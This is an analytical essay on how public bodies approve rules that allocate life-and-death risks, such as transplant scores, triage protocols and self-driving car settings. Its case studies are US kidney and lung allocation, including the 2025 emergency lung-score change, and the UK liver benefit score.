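# Prior Public Authorization of AI Decision Rules in Life-and-Death Domains

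## What is approved in advance, and what makes approval legitimate

A harm-allocation rule settles, wholly or partly, who bears a risk of death or serious injury, or who gets a scarce means of avoiding it. A transplant score is one example, because it ranks the patients waiting for an organ and the patient at the top gets the first offer. A hospital's triage protocol is another, because it determines which patients get a ventilator when there are too few. A self-driving car may have a setting that determines how much room it leaves a cyclist when a lorry is coming the other way. This is also a harm-allocation rule, because a wider gap is safer for the cyclist and riskier for the people in the car. Some of these rules run as software, and others are paper documents used on hospital wards.

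Prior public authorization is the approval of such a rule, before use, by a body that acts for the public and can refuse. This approving body may be a board, an agency, a minister, a legislature or a panel. A committee that can only comment does not authorize anything. (US health insurers use the phrase "prior authorization" for their own consent to pay for a patient's treatment, which is something else.)

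Much of what an approving body has to judge is numerical, including a rule's weights and thresholds. A weight is the share of a total score that one consideration can contribute, and a threshold is the value at which a rule switches from one action to another. Suppose an invented transplant score gives up to 60 points for urgency and 40 for expected benefit. Patient A has 90 per cent of the possible urgency and 30 per cent of the possible benefit, which makes 54 + 12 = 66 points. Patient B has 50 and 80 per cent, which makes 30 + 32 = 62, so A gets the organ. If both weights are 50, the same patients score 45 + 15 = 60 and 25 + 40 = 65, so B gets it. Doctors can use medical evidence to predict the results of each pair of weights, but not to establish which pair is right.

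### Four things a body can approve

A ministry regulating how a self-driving car passes a cyclist could approve different things. It could approve a written rule that the car must keep 1.5 metres from the cyclist, or 1.2 metres only if a vehicle is coming the other way. It could instead set a performance standard, such as a maximum number of deaths per billion kilometres, and let the manufacturer find distances that meet it. It could approve a particular system, meaning one model of car with one version of its software, after reviewing test results. Or it could approve a procedure for making later decisions, under which the manufacturer may change the distances if it tests each change, records it and tells the ministry.

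A written rule is the easiest of these for outsiders to argue with. Anyone can read "1.5 metres" and object to it, though nobody can tell from the number alone how many people will die. A performance standard does address deaths, but it can hide harm to one group. Suppose that human drivers in some country kill 100 car occupants and 20 cyclists a year, and that self-driving cars would kill 50 occupants and 30 cyclists. The new cars would easily pass a standard based on total deaths, which fall from 120 to 80, even though cyclist deaths rise by half. A subgroup test would catch this, because it checks how a rule affects each group as well as the total.

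When a body approves a particular system, the evidence applies to the system on the road, at least until the next software update. *Certified Safe* (2024) urges governments to consider approval regulation for the most capable AI models. Approving a procedure handles updates better, but the approving body then consents to rules it has never seen. The choice narrows further when a model has learned the rule from data instead of people writing it, because there may be no readable list of weights to approve.

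### Before the harm or after it

Societies deal with many dangers after harm has occurred. Liability lets an injured person sue, and a court decides whether somebody must pay. An inquiry reconstructs what went wrong and recommends changes. Both work from what actually happened, whereas approval relies on a forecast, and neither makes a harmless product wait. Waiting for approval can also lead to deaths that a safer product would have prevented. These deaths are harder to see than a crash because nobody can identify the people who would have been spared if a safer car had been approved sooner.

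Liability fits a harm-allocation rule badly, though. If patient B in the example above dies waiting, it would not be enough for B's family to show that other weights would have favoured B, because some patient dies under every set of weights, and the other people on the list are not in court. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Access to Health Care* raises a similar difficulty about courts that decide what a right to health includes. In Colombia, patients file suits called tutelas, some of them for services outside the defined benefit package. To decide such a case well, a court would have to know what the health system can sustain given everyone else's claims. The entry finds it less controversial for judges to make the health ministry state its criteria and process, and then check that it kept to them. On that view, courts police an approving body but do not replace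 it. Georgetown Law (2026) goes further, calling the court-centred model of holding government agencies to account no longer fit for purpose.

In *Democratic Accountability and Policing*, Ponomarenko and Friedman call accountability "front-end" when public rules are in place before officials act. They note that this is common in most of government. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, asks for comments before it announces new emission standards, and a school board typically holds a hearing before it changes a bus route. Prior authorization also requires that someone have the power to reject a proposed rule.

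The case for deciding rules in advance is stronger when software applies them. Human drivers who meet a cyclist and a lorry on a narrow road react within half a second, and not all in the same way. A fleet of automated cars follows one rule on every road, so a mistake in it repeats until someone changes the code, and nobody can intervene during the half-second. The manufacturer also has to choose how much room the car leaves the cyclist before anyone knows who the cyclist will be. This has some appeal, because people can debate the rule without knowing whether it will save or kill them. But they do know some facts that affect their risk, such as whether they cycle or have a rare blood type.

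Automation can also change who makes the choice. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) observe in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that it often requires outside specialists, who end up making policy without the original institution's authority. One of their examples is COMPAS, a risk score for pre-trial detention decisions in the United States, which gave a company, Northpointe, an influence over people's liberty that had belonged to the state.

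### Two kinds of legitimacy

A body has normative legitimacy if it has the right to decide and those affected have reason to accept its decisions. It has perceived legitimacy if people regard it and its decisions as rightful. Stone and Mittelstadt, who call the second kind "descriptive" and associate it with the sociologist Max Weber, warn that the two often differ. Volkswagen and Enron were seen as upstanding companies until their misconduct became public. Stone and Mittelstadt expect the gap to be wider for automated decisions, because people stop questioning what they deal with every day, computation looks objective, and owners often keep the systems' workings secret.

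They argue just as firmly that accuracy, expertise, efficiency and even fairness do not give anyone the right to decide. Even if a transplant score predicted survival perfectly, that would not settle who had the right to choose survival as the goal.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, examines perceived legitimacy and reaches a compatible conclusion, that a system can perform well and the public may still not recognize its authority. Abiri's evidence is social media, which gave far more people a means to speak, while the public came to doubt that a handful of firms should set the terms. Abiri proposes making the rules in institutions that people already treat as authoritative, explaining them in ways that local people find credible, and guaranteeing impartial review of contested decisions.

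Perceived legitimacy calls for some care because it is easier to measure than whether people have reason to accept a rule. If 80 per cent of people in a survey approve of a rule whose weights they have never seen, their approval is weak evidence that they have reason to accept those weights. Their opinion still matters in practice, because people who distrust an organ allocation system may decline to donate.

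Stone and Mittelstadt consider three possible sources of a right to decide: consent, public reason and democratic authorization. Consent often fails because the systems are opaque and people cannot opt out. Public reason, which requires those in power to justify their power with reasons all reasonable citizens could accept, helps but leaves many questions open. They are cautiously optimistic about democratic authorization. All three face a difficulty Binns describes, which is that reasonable people disagree about the ethical standards an algorithm should meet and about what counts as good enough evidence for its decisions.

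### Accountability for reasonableness

This difficulty arose in health systems well before it arose in software. Daniels (2000), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, describes how some countries with universal coverage set up national commissions to write principles for rationing, which one critic, Holm, judged too general and unclear to use. Most people agree that the sickest deserve some priority, but they disagree about how much when the same money would do far more good for people who are somewhat less ill. They also disagree about when modest benefits to many should outweigh large benefits to a few.

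Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, proposed that people who cannot agree on the principles might still agree on a process. They called it accountability for reasonableness. Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness: an update*, give it four conditions:

- Publicity: the body is fully open about the grounds for its decisions.
- Relevance: the decisions rest on reasons that the people with a stake in them can agree are relevant.
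- Revision and appeal: new evidence and new arguments can change a decision, and those affected have a way to challenge it.
- Enforcement: someone makes sure that the body actually meets the other conditions.

A triage protocol that met these conditions would be published with its reasoning. It would exclude criteria, such as a patient's fame, that fair-minded people would consider irrelevant. A doctor or a disability organization could contest any part of it, and a regulator or a court could compel the hospital to listen. Small design details also matter. Daniels cites a study of committees that decided on new medical technologies, in which the single lay member of the cardiac committee was less effective than the three on the cancer committee.

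The framework began in American managed care and has spread well beyond it. It influenced Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises on which treatments the National Health Service should fund. Wong, in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, recommends it for choosing between rival measures of fairness in algorithms, arguing that the choice is political. *"Just" accuracy?* (2022) applies it to AI that allocates medical resources and concludes that such systems must be explainable.

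Daniels considers it an advantage of the process that a committee need not state its principles in advance and can work out its reasons as real cases arrive. This advantage does not transfer well to software, because a transplant score needs its weights from the first day. The revision condition therefore matters more for automated rules. One way to force revision is a sunset clause, which ends an approval on a set date unless the body renews it.

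The main objection to the framework is that a body can meet all four conditions and still approve an unjust rule. Badano (2017), in *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism*, argues that the relevance condition excludes little. Cost-effectiveness is plainly relevant to rationing, so a body may rely on it heavily, but it adds up gains across people. Suppose one treatment gives 1,000 patients an extra month each and another, at the same cost, gives 50 patients an extra year each. The first treatment has the larger total, about 83 years to 50, but choosing it means that fifty people each lose a year for the sake of a total that no single person enjoys. Badano also objects that the framework gives no principle for balancing relevant reasons when they conflict. Committee members then fall back on intuitions that they cannot fully explain, which can conceal the influence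 of custom and vested interests. Charlton and colleagues (2024), in *The ethical canary*, add that people also disagree about what makes a procedure fair, so relying on procedure does not avoid disagreement.

Daniels and Sabin hold that general requirements of justice, such as non-discrimination, constrain the results of the process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with roulette, where any result of a fair spin is fair, whereas following the steps does not make a committee's result fair if the committee discriminates by race or gender. Rid (2009), in *Justice and procedure*, called this "constrained pure procedural justice" and argued that the four conditions need amending before they reliably deliver it. Daniels replied in *Just health: replies and further thoughts* that this had always been his view, and added that a body may have to vote if deliberation does not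 produce agreement.

This reply works against a discriminatory rule if someone runs a subgroup test, which is needed because a rule can disadvantage a group without naming it. It does not settle the case of the thousand and the fifty, because reasonable people disagree about whether small gains should add up, and no principle they already share excludes either answer. A procedure may be able to offer the losers no more than reasons and a chance to reopen the matter, without guaranteeing that the rule is just. Written weights help a little with the problem of intuition, because people can see a weight of 60 but not a committee member's hunch, though the choice of 60 over 50 may itself be a hunch.

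### Capture, expertise and override

Badano's worry about vested interests is familiar in the study of regulation as capture, in which a body's decisions consistently shift away from the public interest and towards a special interest. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss 2014) defines capture more narrowly, as a shift that benefits the regulated industry and happens "by the intent and action of the industry itself" (quoted in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*). The broader definition suits harm-allocation rules better, because the pressure may come from hospitals or armed forces as well as from companies.

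Either version needs an independent idea of the public interest, or every lenient decision will look like capture. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests looking to statutes. That helps where a statute is specific, but a law that merely calls for "equitable" allocation is compatible with a weight of either 60 or 50.

The people who built a system tend to have much of the expertise needed to foresee what a rule will do. Delegated approval, in which the regulated firm or its staff perform part of the approving body's work, is appealing because it gives the body expertise it lacks. But it also gives the firm a say in its own approval.

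Experts can tell a transplant board how many more patients would survive if both weights were 50, but their training gives them no special authority to decide that survival should count for that much. An override is a decision by the body with final authority against the advice of its own experts. Unless the reasons for an override are published, outsiders can't tell whether a minister who overrode a panel gave in to a lobby or noticed a value judgement in a technical recommendation.

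The same questions therefore apply to a transplant board, an aviation regulator and a defence ministry. Who decides, and can they really refuse? What evidence do they use, and who produced it? Who can object before and after approval, and does anyone have to answer them? Do errors come to light through data that the body itself collects, through a lawsuit or a journalist, or only once people have died?

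## Kidney and lung allocation in the United States

When someone in the United States dies and their organs can be transplanted, a computer ranks the patients who could receive each organ. The local organ procurement organization, a non-profit that recovers organs, then offers each one in that order. The ranking rules belong to the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which Congress provided for in 1984. Its members are transplant hospitals, procurement organizations and tissue laboratories, and its board approves a separate policy for each organ. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), a federal agency, oversees the network. The network has left an unusually full record of how a public body approves rules for allocating harm. It spent about ten years on a new kidney rule, and in 2025 it changed the lung rule in five weeks.

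### How the network makes a rule

HRSA's *Modernization in Action* (2025) describes the normal procedure for changing allocation policy. Anyone from a committee member to a regulator can propose a change, but the proposal needs supporting data before a committee takes it on. Each organ has its own committee, which includes transplant doctors, procurement staff and patients. The committee drafts a policy, publishes it for comment and reviews the responses, and then the board votes.

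Most of the evidence comes from simulation. Analysts take past donors and waiting patients, rank the patients under the proposed rule, and use statistical models to estimate who would accept each organ, who would die waiting and how long the recipients would live. They repeat this with different weights and compare the results. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), a federal contractor, keeps much of the data they use. Simulation is good at showing which patients would move up or down the list. It is much worse at predicting whether surgeons and procurement staff would behave differently under a new rule, and the lung decision depended on that question.

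A federal regulation called the Final Rule requires allocation policies to rest on sound medical judgement, avoid wasting organs, and promote both patients' access to transplants and efficient placement. A patient's place of residence may count only as far as those aims require. The regulation does not assign weights to these aims, so the network has to decide how much a shorter flight should count relative to medical urgency. The board then approves a written rule with published numbers.

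### Ten years to a kidney rule

Until 2014 the kidney rule ranked patients mostly by waiting time, with extra points for a close tissue match and for patients whose antibodies would attack most donors' kidneys. Patients could understand this easily, but it meant that a kidney likely to last for decades could go to someone with a few years to live, while a young patient received one that soon failed and then rejoined the queue. The network's kidney committee began looking for a replacement in the early 2000s. David Robinson, who studies the governance of technology, tells the story in *Voices in the Code* (2022).

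The committee's early proposal was to maximize years of life. For each patient and each kidney, a formula called "life years from transplant" took the patient's expected lifetime with the transplant and subtracted the expected lifetime without it, counting a year on dialysis as 0.8 of a year with a working kidney. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 35 years with a given kidney and 15 on dialysis. The gain is 35 − (0.8 × 15) = 23. A 62-year-old who would live 14 years with it and 7 without gains 14 − (0.8 × 7) = 8.4. On this measure the younger patient wins easily, and no realistic wait by the older one would change that unless the rule counted waiting separately, as later drafts did. (Britain has since built its liver score on a similar subtraction.)

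Patients objected soon after seeing the proposal. Clive Grawe, a kidney patient and a main figure in Robinson's account, spoke against it at a public meeting in Dallas in 2007. Older patients stood to lose most, along with people whose other illnesses shortened their expected lives. The predictions were also imprecise for individuals, and few patients could have worked out their own score. Better statistics would not have saved the proposal, because it also faced the problem Badano raises about adding up gains across people. A 62-year-old who has spent six years on dialysis would take little comfort in a larger total of life-years across all patients.

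In 2011 the committee published a simpler idea, which would have offered about four-fifths of kidneys first to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. The remaining fifth, the kidneys likely to last longest, would have gone first to the patients likely to live longest. Age matching would have captured much of the benefit of the complicated formula, and anyone could have checked it. But its simplicity also made it legally vulnerable. Federal civil-rights officials warned that the rule would conflict with the Age Discrimination Act, and the committee dropped it.

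The board approved the replacement in June 2013, and it took effect in December 2014. It kept the idea of matching for longevity, but only for the best 20 per cent of kidneys, which go first to the 20 per cent of adult patients with the longest expected survival after a transplant. The survival estimate uses age, time on dialysis, diabetes and any earlier transplant. Waiting time still counts most for the other kidneys, but patients whose antibodies rule out nearly every donor get much more priority than before. The network also began to count waiting time from the start of dialysis, even for patients who joined the list years later. This helped patients whose doctors had referred them late, among whom Black patients were over-represented.

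The final rule therefore still used age, as one factor in a medical prediction used to allocate a fifth of the kidneys. It is arguable whether this is fairer than an explicit age band. A 65-year-old has almost no chance of ranking in the top fifth for expected survival, so a subgroup test would show a disadvantage under either rule, though a much smaller one under the rule the board adopted. The compromise was also expected to add fewer years of life than a formula designed to maximize them. But the transplant community was willing to accept it, unlike the two earlier proposals.

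Robinson credits four practices for this result: participation by people outside the expert group, openness about how the rule worked, forecasts of what each version would do, and audits after it took effect. He also acknowledges that professionals filled most of the seats at the public meetings, and that arguing about survival curves took time and stamina that many dialysis patients don't have. If the new rule was better, each year of debate also meant another year of allocating kidneys under a worse one.

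### The race multiplier

Those ten years of scrutiny did not cover the estimate of kidney function, which came from outside the kidney rule. A patient who is not yet on dialysis begins to collect waiting time when kidney function falls to 20 or below, on a scale where a healthy young adult scores around 100. Laboratories usually estimate the figure from a blood test, and for years the standard formulas raised the result for Black patients. One widely used version, from 2009, multiplied it by 1.159. If the formula gave 18 before the adjustment, a Black patient's result became 20.9, which was too high to begin collecting waiting time.

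For the adjusted figure to reach 20, the unadjusted one had to fall to 20 ÷ 1.159, or about 17.3. A Black patient losing two units a year would need nearly a year and a half to drop from 20 to 17.3, and would join the list that much later than a white patient with the same blood test results.

In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a formula for estimating kidney function that does not use race. The network's board banned race-based estimates from kidney listing in 2022. From January 2023 it required hospitals to identify Black patients on their lists who would have qualified earlier and to apply for the lost waiting time on their behalf. By the spring of 2024 more than 14,000 people had received credit for an average of about two years.

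This is an impressive correction for a public body, since every patient who gained two years of waiting time moved ahead of someone else. But it came decades after the network began relying on such estimates. The board had approved the threshold of 20 and left the measurement to the medical profession. A subgroup test of the weights alone would have missed the problem, because the weights treated everyone with the same recorded kidney function alike. The test would also have had to examine how laboratories produced that number.

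### The lung score

Before 2023 the lung rule drew circles around the donor's hospital, and a patient just inside a circle could come ahead of a sicker one just outside it. The network replaced the circles with a single score in which distance counts gradually, an approach it calls continuous distribution. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* sets out the original weights and the ones that replaced them in May 2026:

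| Part of the score | What earns points | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | Low chance of surviving a year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Post-transplant outcome | High chance of surviving five years after one | 25 | 23.61 |
| Candidate biology | Blood type, antibodies or height that rule out many donors | 15 | 14.17 |
| Patient access | Being under 18, or having once donated an organ | 25 | 23.61 |
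| Placement efficiency | Being close to the donor's hospital | 10 | 15 |

The score seems to have achieved much of what its designers wanted. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a review of early studies, reports that transplants rose and deaths on the waiting list fell, with no loss of short-term survival after transplant. Access appears to have improved for women and for short patients, who need small lungs. Patients with blood type O, who can accept lungs only from type O donors, still fared worse. Lungs also travelled further, and more of them went to patients ahead of others who ranked higher.

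The 2026 change raised placement efficiency from 10 to 15 points and multiplied everything else by 85/90 to keep the total at 100. Even a five-point change can reverse a ranking, as in this invented example. Under the old weights, patient A has 40.5 points from the medical and access parts of the score, but gets only 20 per cent of the placement points because the donor is far away. Patient B has 33 points from the medical and access parts and gets 90 per cent of the placement points. A scores 40.5 + 2 = 42.5 and B scores 33 + 9 = 42.0, so A gets the offer. Under the new weights, A scores 38.25 + 3 = 41.25 and B scores 31.2 + 13.5 = 44.7, so B gets the offer.

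Placement efficiency gained more than the rise from 10 to 15 points suggests, because the weights of all the other factors fell. Measured in old medical points, the value of a full placement score rose from 10 to 15 × 90/85, or about 15.9, an increase of 59 per cent. A's lead of 7.5 points on the other factors used to hold unless B's share of the placement points was more than 75 percentage points higher than A's. Now B overtakes A if that gap is 48 percentage points.

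That example keeps each patient's share of the placement points fixed, but the real change also replaced the scales that convert distance into points. According to the OPTN (2025) minutes of the lung committee's meeting on 13 November 2025, the vice chair noted that everyone within 1,000 nautical miles of the donor was then receiving about 70 per cent of the points. One alternative the committee studied reduced the share at that distance to 25 per cent. Under the old weight and scales, a patient next to the donor's hospital led one 1,000 nautical miles away by roughly 3 points, 10 against 7. Raising the weight to 15 increases the lead to 4.5 points. Adding the steeper scale increases it to 11.25, because the distant patient then gets only 3.75 points. The scale affects the lead far more than the weight does, but the table above does not show it. The vice chair worried that changing the scales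 could push the system back towards the old circles.

### Organs offered out of sequence

The change was a response to allocation out of sequence, in which a procurement organization skips patients on the list and places an organ with someone further down. Sometimes there is a good reason for this. For example, a surgeon may turn down lungs when the donor is already in the operating room, leaving staff little time to find anyone who can use them. In other cases, staff simply offer the organ to a hospital they expect to accept it.

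According to the OPTN (2025) minutes of the committee's meeting on 17 November, HRSA's representatives estimated that staff placed about 15 per cent of lungs outside the list in 2024, and one in five organs of all kinds the year before the meeting. They estimated that this had affected about 90 per cent of patients on the waiting list. These figures are the strongest part of the case for acting, because the approved rule does not govern a fifth of organs and staff are setting priorities for them without authorization. HRSA's representatives also argued that the network did not conform to its founding statute and was exposed to lawsuits, whose costs diverted money from patients.

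HRSA said the problem arose because the 2023 score had made placement too complicated. According to the OPTN (2025) minutes of 30 October, the median number of different transplant programmes among the first 25 places on a lung list rose from roughly 8 to 15 after the score was introduced. Out-of-sequence placements were more common when that number was high. HRSA also noted that compliance had fallen most in the Northeast and Midwest, where the score changed allocation substantially, and less in the West, where it changed little.

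The committee had reasons to doubt this. Most skipping happened near the top of the list, before staff had called many hospitals, and an HRSA representative conceded that this might be learned behaviour. A small number of procurement organizations accounted for most of the cases. The median time between the first and last electronic notices had fallen since 2023. A member from a procurement organization described a different bottleneck, the time allowed for answers. The first patient's hospital has an hour to answer and each later patient adds half an hour, so reaching the twentieth place can take around 11 hours. A member observed that this holds even when several of the patients are at the same hospital, which suggests that having fewer hospitals on the list would not save much time.

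The committee therefore preferred other remedies. It wanted the network to pursue the organizations that skipped most often and to define the emergencies in which skipping was acceptable. Several members favoured offering lungs to a batch of patients at once. The committee also asked for its earlier, board-approved efficiency measures to take effect. Some of these, which would let hospitals filter out offers they would never accept, were awaiting clearance from the White House's budget office.

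### Five weeks in the autumn of 2025

On 14 October 2025 the lung committee met about a different concern, the poor access of patients with blood type O (OPTN, 2025). Two days later the board asked it to consider changing the distance points to improve compliance. The first simulations, completed by 30 October, kept the existing distance scales. Based on these results, giving placement more weight would probably increase deaths on the waiting list and worsen access for type O patients, although lungs would travel shorter distances. The committee resolved to oppose any change that analysts expected to increase deaths on the waiting list.

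The board wanted a proposal anyway, in time for a vote at its meeting on 20 November. The committee asked for simulations of three new distance scales and saw the results on 17 November. All three cut the median journey by about 100 nautical miles.

| Distance scale | Placement weight | Programmes in the first 25 places | Deaths on the waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points fall to 50% between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles | 18% | 14, down from 16 | Stable |
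| Points fall to 25% over the same range | 15% | 14 | Slightly higher, within the margin of error |
| Full points up to 100 nautical miles, then a fall to 25% | 10% | 15 | A more noticeable rise |

The benefit in these figures is small. If the 2023 score roughly doubled the number of programmes near the top of the list, a cut from 16 to 14 undoes about a quarter of that increase. Nobody had modelled whether staff would stop skipping patients, which was the benefit that mattered, so the board would be weighing a modelled harm against an improvement it could only hope for. A committee member had asked for that modelling on 13 November and was told that no simulation can capture such unpredictable behaviour.

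The harm was uncertain too. The estimated rise in deaths was slight and within the margin of error, so there could have been no rise at all or a larger one than estimated. Patient groups therefore went too far when they later wrote that the modelling showed the change would increase deaths. SRTR's representative added that patients who wait longer may survive to their transplant in much worse condition, which a count of deaths on the list would not show. The shortest patients, many of them women, already had the lowest transplant rates and appeared likely to lose a little more.

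HRSA's answer was to adopt the change, watch the results and reverse it if necessary, with a first check after about two months. Two months is too short to detect a modest rise in deaths, so the option to reverse the change is a weak safeguard. Suppose 1,000 people are waiting and there are 15 deaths for every 100 years of combined waiting time. Over two months they wait about 167 years in total, and 25 die. One participant on 13 November had estimated that a substantial increase in the placement weight would add about two deaths per 100 years of waiting, which would raise the two-month count to 28. Chance alone can easily move the count by five in either direction. SRTR's representative made the same point about the two-month check, without the arithmetic.

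### The vote and the "unanimous opposition"

Patient groups say that the board overruled its experts. In a February letter that 17 other organizations supported, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) wrote that the board had acted "despite unanimous opposition from the Lung Committee". The OPTN (2025) minutes of the board meeting are milder, stating that the committee "unanimously expressed discomfort" with changing the system at that time. They also record a tally of nine in favour, none against and three abstaining for a 15 per cent weight with the scale that falls to 25 per cent, if the board decided that it had to act at once.

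The committee's own minutes show that the patient groups are closer to the truth. On 17 November the vice chair offered four options: the three new scales, or no change until more data came in. Twelve members chose no change, and the minutes record no vote for anything else. They list 16 members as present, so some apparently did not vote. The vice chair then asked which scale members would pick if the board insisted, and that produced the nine votes and three abstentions. The board's minutes give the exact count for this second vote but describe the first only as "discomfort". Someone who read only the board's version could easily think that the experts had backed the plan with some reservations.

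The committee is not neutral. Many of its members work at transplant programmes that gain or lose when distance counts for more, and one described a large central programme that already flew for nearly all its lungs. It is also partly a question of values how much delay in placing organs the country should accept for the sake of its sickest patients. A board might give either reason for an override, but the minutes contain very few reasons of any kind. Those recorded are urgency, a worry that the recent improvement might fade once people no longer felt watched, and the prospect of resuming work on scores for other organs.

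Although the rule had not changed, the board reported that out-of-sequence placement had recently dropped sharply across all organs. The drop was especially large for lungs, to near the level before the 2023 score.

The board approved the change by 30 votes to 2 under an emergency procedure that lets a policy take effect before public comment. The resolution required a comment period within six months of the effective date and set the change to expire twelve months after that date unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it. The resolution's text specified the 15 per cent weight but did not describe the new distance scale, which has the larger effect.

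The OPTN (2026) minutes of 18 June describe a later use of the same procedure. Living donors had passed on HIV in one case and West Nile virus in another because their tests were too old to detect the infections. A recipient of the organ with West Nile virus died. The network's committee on disease transmission asked for emergency action, the leaders of several other committees joined the discussion, and the board shortened the testing window for both viruses to seven days. In this instance, the experts wanted the emergency rule, and it plainly addressed a harm that had already happened.

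### Comment after the rule was in force

The emergency rule then took almost six months to implement. It was still awaiting implementation in February 2026, and the Lung Transplant Foundation told patients to expect it on 7 May. OPTN's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* confirms the new weight and a single distance scale, with points for children reduced in line with the other reductions. According to the OPTN (2026) minutes of 21 May, public comment opened on 20 May and would run until 3 July, slightly longer than usual.

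Those dates weaken the case for an emergency. The rule took effect 24 weeks after the vote, and the comment period lasted a little over six weeks, so the network could have asked the public first and still started on the same day. Perhaps nobody knew in November how long the programming would take, but by February it was clear that the change was not imminent, and the network still planned to hear from the public later.

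Most of the comments on the network's page that discuss the change oppose it. Their number is poor evidence of how widely people share that view, because many repeat the wording of a template letter from the Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026). By the foundation's count, nearly 350 people had used its platform before the final push. The objection from the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation carries more weight. The society objected to the lack of evidence that the remedy would work and to the use of the emergency procedure, and warned that access would worsen for patients with blood type O and those with many antibodies.

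One rural programme took the opposing view. It did 11 transplants in a year before the score and 11 in a year after it, and the average distance to the donor's hospital rose from 185 miles to 681. The sample is very small, and the reported fall in the share of local donors, from 18 per cent to 9, is a change from two donors to one. But distance also matters medically, because longer journeys keep lungs without a blood supply for longer, and in the later year that time exceeded six hours for all 11 transplants.

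According to the OPTN (2026) minutes of 5 June, a board member complained that no new comments on lung allocation had appeared on the comment page since 22 May. HRSA traced the problem to a fault in the page numbering and had contractors correct it.

The board did not take up the lung score quickly after public comment closed. The score is on neither the OPTN (2026) agenda for 16 July nor the OPTN (2026) agenda for 20 August. The sunset clause also works badly because its expiry date is open to a dispute of about half a year. Under the resolution, the twelve months run from the effective date, which points to May 2027. But the OPTN (2026) minutes of the executive committee's February meeting show the six months for public comment counted from the board's approval. If the twelve months are counted the same way, they ended on 20 November 2026.

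### Who controls the network

For most of the network's history, a single non-profit, the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), held the federal contract to run it, and the same people sat on the boards of UNOS and the network. The people who approved the rules and were supposed to hold the contractor to account therefore also governed it. In 2023 Congress opened the work to several contractors. HRSA then organized a special election, and a new network board, separate from the UNOS board, took office on 1 July 2025.

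This freed the board from its contractor but made it more dependent on HRSA. The agency now collects the fees that hospitals pay for each patient they list, holds the network's reserve fund, and chooses the contractors, which the board does not formally evaluate. One contractor, the American Institutes for Research, describes its job as helping HRSA to modernize the governing body. Committees cannot call their own meetings outside the established process (OPTN 2026, minutes of 19 February). In July 2025 HRSA paused all new work on continuous distribution for other organs until the network had dealt with out-of-sequence placement, which gave anyone who wanted scores for those organs a reason to settle the lung question quickly.

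In October 2025 an HRSA representative told the lung committee that it had to address non-compliance soon, but that the agency would not dictate which policy to make. But the executive committee's minutes from the following February describe the emergency change as a response to an HRSA directive. The board held a recorded vote, and two members voted no, so it could formally have refused. It is harder to judge how free the board was in practice. A federal agency answers to elected officials in a way that a committee of transplant doctors does not, and it is entitled to insist that hospitals follow the rules. But if HRSA in effect made the decision, it should have published its reasons for preferring a new weight to better enforcement of the old one.

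Efforts to improve enforcement are continuing. According to the OPTN (2026) minutes of 16 April, out-of-sequence placement had fallen since 2025, and the working group on the problem thought that closer oversight had already changed behaviour. The new lung score took effect three weeks later. The group had also written a standard definition of an organ offer, because the network had previously tracked offers consistently only for organs that surgeons went on to transplant. It was still drafting criteria to identify kidneys that need a faster allocation route, which researchers have also tried to predict with machine learning.

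The law requires a share of the board's members to represent patients and donors. The board fell below that share when Peter Nicastro, a member and transplant recipient, died in early 2026. The OPTN (2026) minutes of 19 March record that the board could not hold any formal vote that day, even to approve its previous minutes, and it had to call a special meeting in April to restore its authority.

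## Liver allocation in the United Kingdom

Britain adopted a formula for livers similar to the life-years formula that the American kidney committee dropped before using it on any patient. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that runs organ donation, introduced this formula, the Transplant Benefit Score, on 20 March 2018. Until then, a donated liver went first to the local transplant centre, whose doctors usually gave it to their sickest suitable patient. Now a computer ranks patients across the country, and NHSBT offers the liver to the person at the top.

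The score covers most adults waiting for a liver from a brain-dead donor. Centres still choose who receives a liver from a donor who died because the heart stopped. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) reports that those livers made up about a quarter of transplants after the change.

### One prediction minus another

NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, a set of slides for hospital staff, explains how the score is calculated. One model predicts the patient's chance of being alive at each point in the next five years without a transplant. A second predicts the same for the five years after receiving this particular liver. Together they use 21 facts about the patient, such as age, diagnosis and blood results, and seven about the donor. Adding up each model's daily chances gives an expected number of days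 alive. If the chance fell steadily from 100 per cent to 80 per cent over the five years, the average would be 90 per cent and the total 0.9 × 1,826, or about 1,643 days. The score is the expected number of days with the transplant minus the expected number without it.

Neither total can exceed five years. To see the effect of this limit, suppose two patients could both use the same liver and doctors know exactly how long each would live.

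| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 3 years | 1 year |
| Survival with a transplant | 35 years | 15 years |
| Full benefit | 35 − 3 = 32 years | 15 − 1 = 14 years |
| Survival with a transplant, counted up to five years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Capped benefit | 5 − 3 = 2 years | 5 − 1 = 4 years |

The cap leaves out 30 of the 32 years the younger patient would gain from a transplant and 10 of the 14 the older patient would gain, which puts the older patient first. Because both are now credited with the same five years of life after a transplant, the ranking depends only on who would die sooner without one. If the younger patient got worse and had 13 months to live without a transplant, she would stand to gain almost 34 years from one and would still rank second.

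A moderately longer cap would not help the younger patient. With a ten-year cap, her original benefit would be 7 years and the older patient's 9, and she would rank higher only if the cap exceeded 17 years. Removing the cap would revive the objection that defeated the American formula, because a 60-year-old would then rank below almost any 30-year-old.

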